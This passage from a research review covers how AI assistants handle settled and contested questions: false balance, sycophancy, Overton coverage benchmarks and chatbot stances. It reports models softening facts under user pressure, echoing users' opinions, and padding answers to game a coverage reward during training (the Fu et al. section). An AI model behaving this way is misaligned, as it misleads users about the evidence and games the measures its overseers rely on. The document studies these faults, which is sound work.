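None of these experiments measured trust in the source. In *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026) tested whether offering both sides would win over people who distrust mainstream news. Their chatbot, Infobot, showed eight headlines about climate change in random order and summarised the articles each participant picked. Participants had to read at least four summaries. Four of the articles were mainstream and four were "alternative". Two of the alternative articles described a secret agenda or plot by powerful people, and the other two objected to climate alarmism.

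The first study analysed 177 people in the United States, 84 with strong general conspiracy beliefs and 93 with weak ones. The strong believers trusted Infobot more than the weak believers did (5.48 out of 7 compared with 4.39), although the researchers had predicted the opposite. They also said they were more likely to use such a chatbot (5.86 compared with 4.05). Both groups chose mainstream articles somewhat more often than alternative ones.

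The reading times were less encouraging. Conspiracy believers spent less time than the other group on three of the four mainstream articles, averaging 13 seconds on one of them compared with the other group's 30. They also spent less time on one of the alternative articles. Perhaps they skimmed what they disagreed with, but Dubey and colleagues point out that the other group may have found the mainstream articles more interesting.

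The two groups were also about equally likely to believe that human emissions cause warming, so the mainstream articles may not have challenged the conspiracy believers. The second study therefore selected people by their beliefs about climate conspiracies, which left 23 believers and 35 others. The believers again trusted Infobot more, at 5.54 compared with 4.54. A survey malfunction lost the reading times for individual articles. According to the paper, participants read 305 alternative articles and 252 mainstream ones. That total of 557 must include people outside the final sample, because 58 people with eight articles each could have read at most 464.

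Neither study had an unbalanced chatbot for comparison, so the results cannot show that balance earned the trust. The believers may have liked chatbots in general, or liked choosing their own articles. Dubey and colleagues accept that they cannot say which features mattered. Participants in the first study had also just read that news chatbots offer "a balanced selection" of items, which presented balance as a merit. And the analysis excluded anyone who read fewer than four articles, so a person who disliked Infobot and quit before then would not have lowered its score.

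The larger gap is that we don't know whether showing people four articles on each side made the science look evenly split. The researchers asked about human-caused warming only once and did not ask how far scientists agree. Dubey and colleagues suggest that conspiracy believers welcomed Infobot because they feel the media under-represent their views. If so, Infobot may have gained some of the extra trust by treating weak claims as equal to strong ones, and designers should not want trust gained that way. The sensible next experiment would compare the same eight articles with and without a weight-of-evidence statement, and measure both trust and perceived expert agreement. If believers trusted the version with the statement nearly as much, designers could keep most of the extra trust without misrepresenting the evidence.

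### Whether models retreat when a user voices doubt

An assistant can correctly classify a claim as settled or contested, then abandon that classification when the user sounds sceptical. A sycophantic assistant would be expected to do this, for example by softening a firm statement about vaccines into "there are different views". Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for this behaviour in three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

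Cheon asked each model questions about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, varying whether the user sounded neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. Some questions asked for a fact, and others presented a common myth as the user's own belief. Cheon reports 135,000 responses, although the design as described would produce 202,500.

The models did not generally retreat into false balance. An automated judge scored them near zero for it at every level of user scepticism. A finer measure, which counted assertive and hedging phrases, showed that Llama used roughly three times as much assertive language about climate science when the user was sceptical. Qwen became moderately more assertive in a softer tone, and Mistral barely changed. A concerned user had almost no effect on any of them, so the models were responding to doubt and not just to emotion.

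The exceptions matter more for design. When a sceptical user repeated a myth about vaccines, Llama's rebuttal became slightly less assertive, whereas its rebuttals of climate myths became more assertive. Qwen did not show this reversal. Cheon also tested five turns of sustained pressure on climate, ending with openly conspiratorial messages. Llama's average assertiveness fell only from 2.63 to 2.54, but its plain statements of fact weakened by 0.38 while its rebuttals of myths strengthened by 0.50. Qwen weakened most overall. The conversations used few questions per condition, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they show how a one-message test could miss an assistant becoming less assertive under pressure.

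Cheon concludes that Mistral was steady largely because it did not detect the scepticism in messages. Cheon trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to distinguish neutral messages from strongly sceptical ones. They did this perfectly for Llama and Qwen, but with only 72% accuracy for Mistral. In the longer conversations, Mistral did start to react and became more assertive.

All three models are far weaker than the leading assistants of late 2026, and Cheon leaves open whether larger commercial models behave the same way. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's published tests, Model Spec Evals, as covering as many of its behavioural rules as possible with a small number of examples. That breadth leaves little room to stay on one question while a user's doubts build up, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's political-bias evaluations test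 for a different fault. A developer can test how its own assistant responds to growing doubt by running Cheon's design with at least five turns and several subjects, since testing only climate change would have made Llama look safer than it was.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* drew attention to the Spec's section "Assume an objective point of view". Under the 2025 text of that section, the assistant should describe significant views fairly and give each one attention according to its support and the strength of its evidence. Where a moral question conflicts with fundamental human rights, the assistant should say plainly that something is wrong.

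Many people may believe that global warming is natural, even though the evidence is against it. The sorting procedure uses evidence to decide how to treat factual claims like this one, and uses the spread of opinion among informed people to help decide which value judgements need a balanced answer.

OpenAI's 2026 essay makes truthfulness and objectivity defaults that a user or a business can change only by explicit instruction, and OpenAI writes that they "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". Under that rule, a user who asks for a one-sided speech arguing that climate change is natural may get one, but the facts in a reply should not change just because a user believes that warming is natural. OpenAI also promises never to use its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT to deliberately compromise objectivity. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified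 how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which is directly relevant to messages like the one about the minimum wage.

The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 says Claude should give balanced information on genuinely contested questions and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. This reticence applies mainly where people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. The constitution explicitly rejects false balance and says Claude should state clear evidence plainly, even when some people will not welcome it.

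The two companies would probably want similar replies to all three example messages, but they differ more in the kind of rule they use. OpenAI's text covers how much attention each view gets, so it offers some guidance on a question where the evidence leans 70/30. Anthropic's covers when to hold back an opinion, and most people could easily classify its two examples, the ethics of abortion and the roundness of the Earth. Whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment lies somewhere between them, and a developer needs more detailed instructions for that question than either example provides.

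Both documents describe how models are intended to behave, and OpenAI says its released models do not yet fully follow its own document. A July 2025 executive order also directed US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral.

### Who decides what is settled?

The procedure gives somebody the power to declare a question closed. TechRadar's article called OpenAI "either naive or disingenuous" for implying that important context can be separated from controversy. A newspaper that wrongly treats a question as closed misleads its own readers, who can buy another paper, but a popular assistant may give the same wrong answer to hundreds of millions of people in private conversations. OpenAI is uneasy about a related power. It writes that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to choose which instructions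 to obey according to its own view of what is good for society.

One reply is that nobody can avoid deciding. An assistant that gives equal room to both explanations of warming still tells its users something about the evidence, and Koehler's participants took in that message even when they could see the correct percentages. This shows that someone has to decide, but not that the developer should be the one to do it.

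A better reply is to cite a verdict from outside the company, naming the survey or scientific assessment, its date and the question the experts were asked. A user who distrusts the developer can then check the source, or object that economists at elite universities are the wrong people to ask. The user can do neither when an assistant says only that "experts agree".

The assistant also has to read the experts' statement carefully, because value judgements get into expert surveys too. Another statement in Koehler's study was that letting taxi fares rise at busy times "raises consumer welfare", and 86% of the economists agreed. One who didn't agree wrote, "Efficiency is NOT the same as welfare!", and added that the policy was probably good but that some people would lose. The economists' agreement is good evidence that higher fares bring out more taxis, but it doesn't settle how much weight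 to give to passengers who can no longer afford the ride home.

Experts have also agreed on things that were false. Doctors blamed most stomach ulcers on stress and acid until the 1980s, when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed the role of a bacterium. An assistant following this procedure in 1975 would have given users the wrong cause, as would any other method that relied on the evidence of the time. Even a balanced answer would have left out the right cause, since hardly anyone was proposing it. This is a good reason to require several independent kinds of evidence before calling a claim settled, and to set a date to review it.

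Political bias in the sorting is harder to rule out, but a team can look for it. If every claim on its settled list contradicts the same party's beliefs, the team may be holding that party to a stricter standard. It can test this by grading claims that are awkward for different groups, such as those about human-caused warming, the safety of genetically modified food and the effects of surge pricing. The aim is to apply the same standard to every claim, even if the resulting list is uneven, since the parties may not be wrong equally often.

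For a disputed case, the team can give the same evidence to two reviewers with opposed politics and ask each to grade separately how settled the claim is. If both call it settled, the assistant gives one answer. If they still disagree after comparing their reasons, the assistant describes the weight of evidence, and the team keeps the reviewers' reasons on file to revisit when new evidence arrives.

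## Collecting the views and stating them fairly

Once a team has decided which parts of a question are contested, it needs to find out what positions people hold on them. There are often more than two. On whether to abolish the death penalty, for example, some supporters of the penalty would execute only mass murderers, some opponents would change their minds if courts never made mistakes, and other people object mainly to decades of appeals. An answer with one case for and one case against may leave out many of these people's views.

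### Missing views and invented ones

A list of views can omit positions that people hold, and it can include positions that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on the subject, measure the two errors separately:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|H|} \qquad\qquad \text{Validity} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|M|}$$

*H* is the set of views people hold on a question, *M* is the set of views in the answer, and *M ∩ H* is the set of views in both. *Overton coverage* is therefore the share of the views people hold that the answer includes. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of positions a society treats as acceptable at a given time.

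Suppose people hold five views on the minimum wage: raise it, leave it alone, abolish it, set it region by region, or top up low pay through the tax system. An assistant's answer states the first three and adds a fourth that nobody holds, that only parents should be entitled to it. The answer includes three of the five views people hold, so its coverage is 3/5 = 0.6. Three of the four views it states are ones people hold, so its validity is 3/4 = 0.75.

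A developer who rewards only coverage encourages the assistant to guess, because an extra guess can raise coverage but never lower it. If the assistant adds ten more positions and one of them happens to be the regional minimum wage, coverage rises to 4/5 = 0.8 while validity drops to 4/14, or about 0.29. The user then reads about ten positions that nobody holds and may conclude that some of them are common.

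Validity is only as reliable as the list of real views. If a survey missed a position, the formula counts that position as invented, so someone should check whether an unmatched view is real before deleting it.

### Asking people: OvertonBench

The most direct way to build the list is to ask people. For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matching the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 15 political questions and 45 about values in everyday life, such as whether piracy is theft and whether it is wrong to leave a dog outside all the time.

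Each participant took three questions. For each question, they wrote a short statement of their own view, then read answers from eight models and rated each answer from 1 to 5 on the question "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?" This produced 28,992 ratings. Participants also voted on at least ten statements that other participants had written.

The researchers grouped people who had voted alike, adapting a method from Polis, an online system for mapping public opinion. An algorithm chose the number of groups for each question, which averaged 9.6 for the political questions and 7.1 for the rest. People approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups, so the groups were distinct but had plenty in common. An answer represented a group's view if the group's members gave it an average rating of at least 4. An answer's coverage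 was the share of groups it represented.

The eight models were GPT-4.1 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemma 3-27B from Google, Llama 3.3-70B and Llama 4 Maverick from Meta, and V3 and R1 from DeepSeek. Adjusted for question difficulty, their scores ranged from roughly 0.35 for Gemma to 0.41 for DeepSeek V3. An answer that represented exactly one group on every question would have scored 0.169. Counting a view if any of the eight models represented it would have raised the score to only 0.687, so nearly a third of the views were not adequately represented by any model.

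Poole-Dayan and colleagues also calculated a weighted score, which counts each view in proportion to how many people hold it. The average was 0.48. Representing only the largest group each time would have scored 0.524, and DeepSeek V3 was the only model to beat that. The researchers suggest that ratings within large groups may vary more, which would make it harder for an answer to reach an average rating of 4.

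The death penalty results show why a designer needs both scores. The algorithm found nine views among the respondents. DeepSeek R1 represented four of them and GPT-4.1 three, so R1 had the higher coverage. But only 6.6% of respondents held one of the four views R1 represented, compared with 41% for GPT-4.1's three. About 60 people answered each question, so 6.6% is four people, one for each view. A team could reasonably set aside a view held by one person until a larger survey finds others who share it.

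The benchmark also inherits a loose definition of which views to include. A view qualifies if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population agree with it. The second condition would admit the belief that climate change is mostly natural, so before measuring coverage, a designer has to remove claims that the evidence has settled.

An answer with higher coverage represents more people, but it may not look fairer to them. Other researchers had already measured the *perceived slant* of seven of these models, meaning the political lean that readers see in their answers. On the political questions, models with higher coverage tended to have more perceived slant (a correlation of 0.41), and o4-mini had the most of both. With only seven models, though, a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

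### How far to trust the automated scores

Surveying a thousand people about every new model is expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues built an automated judge. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written opinion and that person's ratings of seven answers, and asked it to predict the person's rating of an eighth. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, only slightly better than the 0.70 they got by averaging the person's other seven ratings.

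The researchers report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the judge's scores and the human ones on the political questions, but this overstates how well the two agree. They replaced the human ratings for one model at a time and kept those for the other seven, so most of each ranking could hardly change. When all eight models are ranked by the judge's scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. It rises to about 0.68 without Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which people ranked seventh and the judge ranked first.

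Scores for newer models are rough because they depend on judges like this one. On the political questions, Grok-4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.188, all below o4-mini's 0.362. All of these models are older than the leading assistants of late 2026.

### Searching for views and generating them

A survey misses people outside its sample and opinions that have formed since, and no developer can survey every question users might ask. An assistant that searches the web can collect views from documents instead, but its answer then depends on what the search returns.

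Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, tested how one-sided sources affect AI answers to 210 controversial questions. They added factually sound documents that argued for only one side, until these made up an average of 18.9% of the material from ProCon, a website that collects arguments for and against. All four models' answers moved towards the favoured side, and moved further as the share of one-sided documents grew. Fact-checking would not catch this, because the individual claims can all be true.

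Their remedy runs after the search and before the model writes its answer. A small classifier labels each document as supporting, opposing or neutral. The program then passes the model two supporting documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one, along with an instruction to avoid bias. The researchers scored answers on a scale from −1, where every answer opposes the proposition, to +1, where every answer supports it. The remedy moved the average score 0.106 to 0.350 closer to zero, depending on how many documents they had added and on which side. Classifying 20 documents took about 1.5% as long as writing the answer.

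A list of documents chosen for variety can still be one-sided, and instructing the program to be fair won't supply a side that the search missed. In the minimum-wage case, the program would have to search again for the missing argument.

However, an average score of zero doesn't show that each answer was balanced, because 105 answers one-sided in favour and 105 one-sided against would also average zero. A quota of two for and two against also reduces every question to two sides, which would lose most of the nine views on the death penalty.

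A model can also list the views itself, which is inexpensive and works on questions that nobody has surveyed. *Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2024) simulates a discussion among model-generated personas, using government data to match them to the national population. The result is still the model's guess at what such people think. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a plausible persona is not a real respondent, and that generating many personas does not show how common their opinions are.

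Models are also poor at telling views apart. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from structured online debates and Reddit discussions, found that models overestimate the number of viewpoints and misread concessions. Someone who writes "some jobs may go, but the rise is worth it" concedes a point to the other side but still holds one view. An assistant that reads this as two views would list one the writer doesn't hold.

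The methods can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. For the non-political questions in OvertonBench, a model wrote eight starting statements so the first participants had something to vote on. A team could similarly use a model and a web search to propose views, then keep only those that real people endorse. It could do this only for the questions users ask most, and describe the lists for other questions as incomplete.

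### Getting a model to cover more views

A developer with a good list of views still has to get the assistant to use it. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) compares three ways to do this.

The simplest method is explicit prompting, or telling the model to give several perspectives. The second method, Modular Pluralism, trains a set of small models on writing from different communities, collects a comment from each and has a larger model merge them. Fu and colleagues used six community models. Their own method, the third, trains a single model to give several views without being asked.

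In this training, the model writes several answers to the same prompt. A program scores each answer, and the training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. An answer can earn up to 1.5 points for covering the views on a reference list, 0.3 for stating views that differ from each other and 0.2 for following the required format. Each stated view can match only one view on the list, so one vague sentence can't earn credit for several.

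Without the points for distinct views, the model's answers kept getting longer after about 20 training steps and became more repetitive, while coverage barely changed. The model was padding its answers, which gave it more chances of a match. The scoring still doesn't penalise invented views, because a view that nobody holds counts as distinct. A penalty for low validity would be an obvious improvement.

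Fu and colleagues tested all three approaches on an adjusted version of OvertonBench, using a different automated judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Model or system | Explicit prompting | Trained to give several views |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.295 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.326 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.394 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.337 | 0.428 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.421 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.441 | not tested |

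Modular Pluralism scored 0.389. Training helped every small model, but GPT-5.4 did best with only a prompt. On the researchers' own test, however, the trained Qwen3-8B scored higher, with 47.2 out of 100 compared with 39.2 for both GPT-5.4 and Modular Pluralism. The training examples and that test came from the same dataset, whose views a language model wrote and people later checked, so the trained models had probably learned partly how that dataset expresses opinions. For a developer with access to a strong model, prompting is the sensible starting point, and training is more useful for a small, cheap one.

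Wu and Bodhwani note that merging community models cannot restore the views of a community that has no model, and that splitting one community into two can increase its influence even if no one's views change. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) tested whether models could predict how people's answers to survey questions divide. Where people were split, both Modular Pluralism and direct prompting put too much weight on a single answer.

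### When the user has already given an opinion

All of these scores come from neutral questions, but users often state their own views when they ask. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, measured the difference this makes. They used about 1,200 Reddit threads from three communities that discuss economics, politics and personal disputes. Their method, PluralEval, splits the comments into single opinions, groups matching ones and uses a language model to check which groups an answer includes.

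Coverage fell when the prompt revealed the user's belief, because models left out opposing views. GPT-4.1 also became less accurate at judging public opinion. In one test on the personal disputes, Mundada and colleagues asked it which of two opinions had received more votes. It was right 77.4% of the time when the prompt didn't state the user's belief and 71.2% when it did.

The absolute coverage figures are probably too high. The checking model agreed with human raters on 80% of 100 sample pairs, and most of its errors came from accepting opinions that were only similar. The researchers also pooled the views from several answers to each question, while a real user reads one. Neither problem obviously explains the fall in coverage, since both apply with and without a stated belief.

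A user who asks neutrally about the death penalty is likely to get a fuller range of views than one who asks, "Raising the minimum wage just destroys jobs, right?", though the second user needs it more. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) describes how a model could represent every view across all its conversations and still repeat each user's own opinion back to them. A developer who checked only the overall mix of answers would miss the problem.

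One possible remedy is to split the work into two steps. The assistant would first rewrite the message as a neutral question, such as "What happens when the minimum wage rises, and is it worth it?", and list the main views. It would then return to the original message and write a reply from that list. The PluralEval result suggests that the first step would produce a fuller list, but a developer would have to test whether the final reply would still include the opposing views.

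### Whether people would recognise their own view

An answer can mention a view and still misrepresent it. Many supporters of the death penalty would reject the statement "supporters want revenge". "Supporters think some murders are so terrible that no lesser punishment is just" is much closer to what a supporter might say. Similarly, many opponents of the minimum wage would accept "opponents fear that employers will stop hiring the least experienced people" but reject "opponents put profits before workers".

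The natural test is to show the statement to people who hold the view and ask whether they recognise it as theirs. OvertonBench comes close, because the people who hold each view rate the answer. Software that compares the meaning of sentences could easily accept the line about revenge.

An answer's fairness also depends on how much space it gives each view. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) adapted the OvertonBench score to medical dilemmas in which different values favour different decisions. Models scored 0.86 out of 1 for mentioning the values on both sides, but only 0.61 for giving them balanced emphasis. They may have written more about the values that supported their own recommendation. A team that checks only whether each view appears would miss this imbalance.

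People can also approve of a statement for bad reasons. A supporter of the death penalty may want the answer to say that executions deter murder, which research has not established. Supporters can confirm that they believe this, but their approval isn't evidence that it is true. The assistant can report that many supporters hold this belief and then describe the evidence.

### Maximum equal approval

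*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a rule for choosing between answers. The developer surveys people on each side of an issue and asks whether an answer fairly includes their perspective, even if it includes others too. The best answer is approved by the same percentage of people on every side, with that percentage as high as possible. Stray calls this *maximum equal approval* and compares it to Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy.

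Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, first considers the simpler goal of an assistant that never changes anyone's opinion. A developer could train for this by penalising any shift in users' opinions. But the assistant would then have an incentive to hide a good argument, or even to lie, whenever the truth might change someone's mind.

Suppose a team has two answers to the death penalty question. The first is approved by 80% of supporters and 80% of abolitionists, and the second by 90% of supporters and 60% of abolitionists. Under Stray's rule, the team would choose the first. It would also choose the first by average approval if the two sides were the same size, since the averages would be 80% and 75%. But if supporters made up 70% of users, the second answer's average would be 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81%, slightly higher than the first's. Whenever supporters are more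 than two-thirds of users, a team that maximises average approval will pick the answer that four in ten abolitionists consider unfair.

If a third answer had 90% approval among supporters and 85% among abolitionists, it would fail a strict test of equal percentages, even though both groups would rate it above the first answer. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously, which handles this case better. The team would then compare the lowest approval each answer receives from either side, and the third answer would win with 85%. Surveys can't establish exact equality anyway, because with 100 people on each side, a result of 80% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

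The rule is harder to apply when there are more than two sides. If each of the nine groups in the OvertonBench death penalty data counted as a side, one person with an unusual opinion could determine which answer wins. A team should therefore set a minimum group size before it sees the ratings.

### Whose opinions count

Coverage and equal approval both depend on who takes part in the survey. OvertonBench's participants were all in the United States, where some states still carry out executions. The same questions would probably produce a different set of views in a country that abolished the death penalty decades ago. PluralEval relies on Reddit users, who are disproportionately male. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found only four eligible studies of this kind of coverage, none of which measured it separately by country or for groups within a population.

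A high overall approval rate can hide a group that an answer serves badly. If 80% of the respondents on one side are men, approval of 90% among men and 40% among women still comes to 80% overall. Breaking the results down would reveal this, but results for smaller groups are less certain. With 25 women in the sample, the margin of error for their approval rate could approach 20 percentage points.

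A survey may leave out some of the people most affected. For example, a survey of adults about the minimum wage excludes 16-year-olds looking for their first job. Stray presents maximum equal approval as a democratic default for cases where nobody has more specific knowledge, but a default can't determine who belongs to the relevant public. The developer has to decide that and should say what it decided, for example by publishing the country, date and size of the survey behind each list.

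A company with users around the world could keep a separate list of views for each country. That would suit a topic like the minimum wage, where laws and labour markets differ. But in a country that punishes people for criticising the government, few will admit to a critical view in a survey, so a local list would leave that view out. The assistant would then repeat the censorship while scoring well on coverage. Adding views that are common elsewhere would reduce this risk, but it would lower the answer's validity score if the team measured it against the local survey alone.

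## Choosing between a balanced answer, an opposing one and several voices

A developer who has a fair list of views still has to decide how the assistant will present them. If a user asks, "Raising the minimum wage just destroys jobs, right?", the assistant could give a balanced answer. It could reinforce the user's opinion with more arguments about job losses. It could act as an *opposing assistant*, which argues against whatever position the user takes and would here make the case for an increase. It could divide the views among several personas, such as a restaurant owner and a low-paid cleaner, who each give their own reply. It could also decline to discuss the subject.

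An opposing assistant disagrees with users even when they are right, unlike one that only corrects mistakes. If a user says that climate change is mostly natural, both assistants will disagree. But if the next user says that people have caused most of the warming, the opposing assistant will disagree again and have to argue for something false. Like a sycophantic assistant, it bases its position on the user's view instead of the evidence. Developers should therefore consider an opposing assistant only for the contested parts of a question.

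### Three chatbots and one question about growth

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, compared three of these stances. They asked 83 students whether economic growth helps to protect the environment, and each student discussed the question with one chatbot for five to ten rounds. The balanced chatbot met each of the student's arguments with one point in its favour and one against. The opposing chatbot replied along the lines of "I understand, but I disagree, because...", and the reinforcing one began "I completely agree with you, because...". All three ran on GPT-3.5, which was an old model by the time the study appeared.

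Next, the students spent about ten minutes discussing the same question with a research assistant they believed was another participant. The research assistant followed a script, first disagreeing with every student and then working towards agreement. The students rated the chatbot only after this second conversation.

| Chatbot | Students | Changed position | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 29 | 9 (31%) | 5.49 |
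| Opposing | 27 | 16 (59%) | 4.56 |
| Reinforcing | 27 | 9 (33%) | 5.17 |

The trust questions covered, among other things, whether the chatbot's advice seemed credible and free of a hidden agenda, so they measured perceived trust fairly directly. Students trusted the opposing chatbot significantly less than the other two. The balanced chatbot had the highest average trust score, but its lead over the reinforcing chatbot could easily be due to chance. This experiment compared the balanced chatbot with unbalanced ones, which Dubey and colleagues' test of a balanced news chatbot did not do.

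The result on opinions is weaker than it looks, because only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. Even that difference had a p-value of about 0.03, which would not meet the stricter threshold Song and colleagues used elsewhere in the study to account for making three comparisons. The difference between the opposing and reinforcing chatbots was nearly as large but not significant, although a summary table in the paper lists the opposing chatbot as changing more opinions than both of the others. The groups were so small that four students answering differently would change a result by about 15 percentage points.

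Oddly, a third of the students who talked to the reinforcing chatbot changed their answer, even though the chatbot gave them only reasons to keep it. Perhaps many of them held their opinions loosely and would have changed them after any conversation. The study can't rule this out because it had no group that skipped the chatbot. If they did, the balanced chatbot itself may have changed hardly any minds. Switching to "I am not sure" also counted as a change, so the 59% for the opposing chatbot includes students it only made unsure.

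The topic may matter as well. Song and colleagues note that the link between growth and the environment is fairly abstract and unlikely to define many people's identity. Someone with a firm view on the death penalty may be harder to persuade and quicker to take offence.

Of the 27 students who talked to the opposing chatbot, three called it pushy or rigid, and two complained that it had no consistent position. Song and colleagues blame the inconsistency on the design, because the chatbot switched sides to keep disagreeing when a student came round to its view. One student complained that "it changed its opinion to mine when I questioned it once", though the chatbot may simply have given in. Either way, the student had good reason to discount its earlier arguments. Yet 14 students in this group said the chatbot had helped them prepare, and eight of them credited its reasoning.

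The chatbot's stance also affected how often students agreed with the research assistant they talked to afterward. They agreed in 49% of exchanges after the reinforcing chatbot, 39% after the balanced one and 31% after the opposing one. Only the difference between 49% and 31% was statistically significant. The higher agreement may reflect better manners or less careful thought, and the study can't show which.

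### Why people call a disagreeing chatbot biased

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 people in total, that used fiercer political disputes and newer models. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the set-up. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version to affirm the participant's views on gun control and another to question them, and gave a third no instructions. A control group talked to a chatbot about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment, with 1,019 participants, used GPT-5 and extended the design to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

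Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, quotes figures from the paper showing that the sycophantic chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain. The disagreeable chatbot reduced both, and Iyer gives the fall in extremity as 2.28 points compared to the control condition. That small change is about what one would expect from a brief chat on a subject participants had probably argued about for years. GPT-4o without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme.

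Participants consistently preferred the sycophantic chatbots to the disagreeable ones. They saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although both had been instructed to take a side. The pattern resembles Cheng and colleagues' finding that people were about as likely to call a flattering adviser "objective" as a critical one. Designers should therefore treat ratings of bias as partly a measure of how much users disagree with an answer, not as proof that it was slanted or fair.

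The third experiment, with 1,183 people and three models (GPT-5, Claude and Gemini), tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some versions of the chatbots gave facts about the issue, while others only validated the participant or disagreed. When the chatbots gave facts, people who had talked to the sycophantic version ended up with more extreme views than people who had talked to the disagreeable one. Without facts, the two groups' views did not differ in extremity. How much people enjoyed the conversation, however, depended mainly on whether the chatbot validated them.

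This is the study's most useful result for designers, because it suggests they can adjust the two separately. An assistant could acknowledge why someone worries about restaurant jobs and then give the evidence on both sides. Doing so might keep much of the enjoyment without the one-sided facts that made attitudes more extreme. The experiment did not test that combination, so this remains a reasonable guess.

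Some support comes from an experiment whose abstract appears on the website Human Progress. About 1,500 people received AI advice on 30 kinds of decisions from economics and the social sciences. The model flattered them and gave more reasons for whatever they were already inclined to do. Even so, its advice moved them away from their initial leanings on average, contrary to what most surveyed experts had predicted.

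One possible explanation is that people already know most of the arguments on their own side. Suppose an assistant gives the minimum-wage user six reasons to expect job losses and four reasons not to. If the user had already thought of five of the six and none of the four, then four of the five new reasons point away from their opinion. An answer that favors the user's side can therefore still broaden what they know. Designers shouldn't rely on this, since a more sycophantic assistant could leave out the four opposing reasons. But it suggests that including the other side's facts matters more than removing every friendly phrase.

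Perceived bias can also make arguments less effective. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans who disagreed with mainstream economists on one of six policy topics. ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, had three rounds of conversation to persuade them of the economists' view while staying truthful. Beforehand, some participants read a warning that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger version added a photograph of Sam Altman, a founder of OpenAI, with a politician from that party. Perceived bias made the chatbot less persuasive. The participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments judged the disagreeable chatbot to be biased without any such warning, and it still had a small effect on them. The effect might have been larger if they had thought it fair.

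### What people choose and what they call neutral

In a survey of more than 2,000 people in 70 countries, 77% wished that AI did better at offering alternative viewpoints and corrective information, according to *Designed to Agree*, an article on the Collective Intelligence Project's research. But people who say this in a survey may choose differently once an AI has disagreed with them.

Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people briefly discuss a personal problem with each of three assistants: a sycophantic one, a neutral one that presented several perspectives, and a challenging one that offered counterarguments. The assistants were unlabeled and came in random order. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. Those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say that their choice gave the most objective advice. So disagreement doesn't look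 biased to everyone, although these people had chosen it.

In the three-week study in the same paper, about 84% of participants finished all 12 conversations, and the share did not differ significantly between the sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants. The researchers paid participants, with a bonus for finishing, so the completion rate doesn't predict how many ordinary users would stay. But the result suggests that people can tolerate a challenging assistant for several weeks if they have another reason to come back.

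The best evidence on neutrality in answers to political questions comes from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, who had 10,007 Americans compare pairs of answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics, producing 180,126 judgements. Participants, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. They saw one widely used model as leaning left on 24 of the 30 topics. When the researchers prompted the models to take a neutral stance, the answers expressed more ambivalence and participants saw them as more neutral. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models in future.

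The researchers doubt that readers saw slant simply because they disliked the facts in an answer. Most of the topics involved trade-offs between values, which facts cannot settle, and Democrats, Republicans and independents all saw slant. The researchers also caution that perceived slant is only one of several things a company should measure. Ambivalence is appropriate for the death penalty, but an assistant that became more ambivalent about the causes of climate change would be getting worse. Developers should instruct an assistant to be neutral only in the contested parts of an answer.

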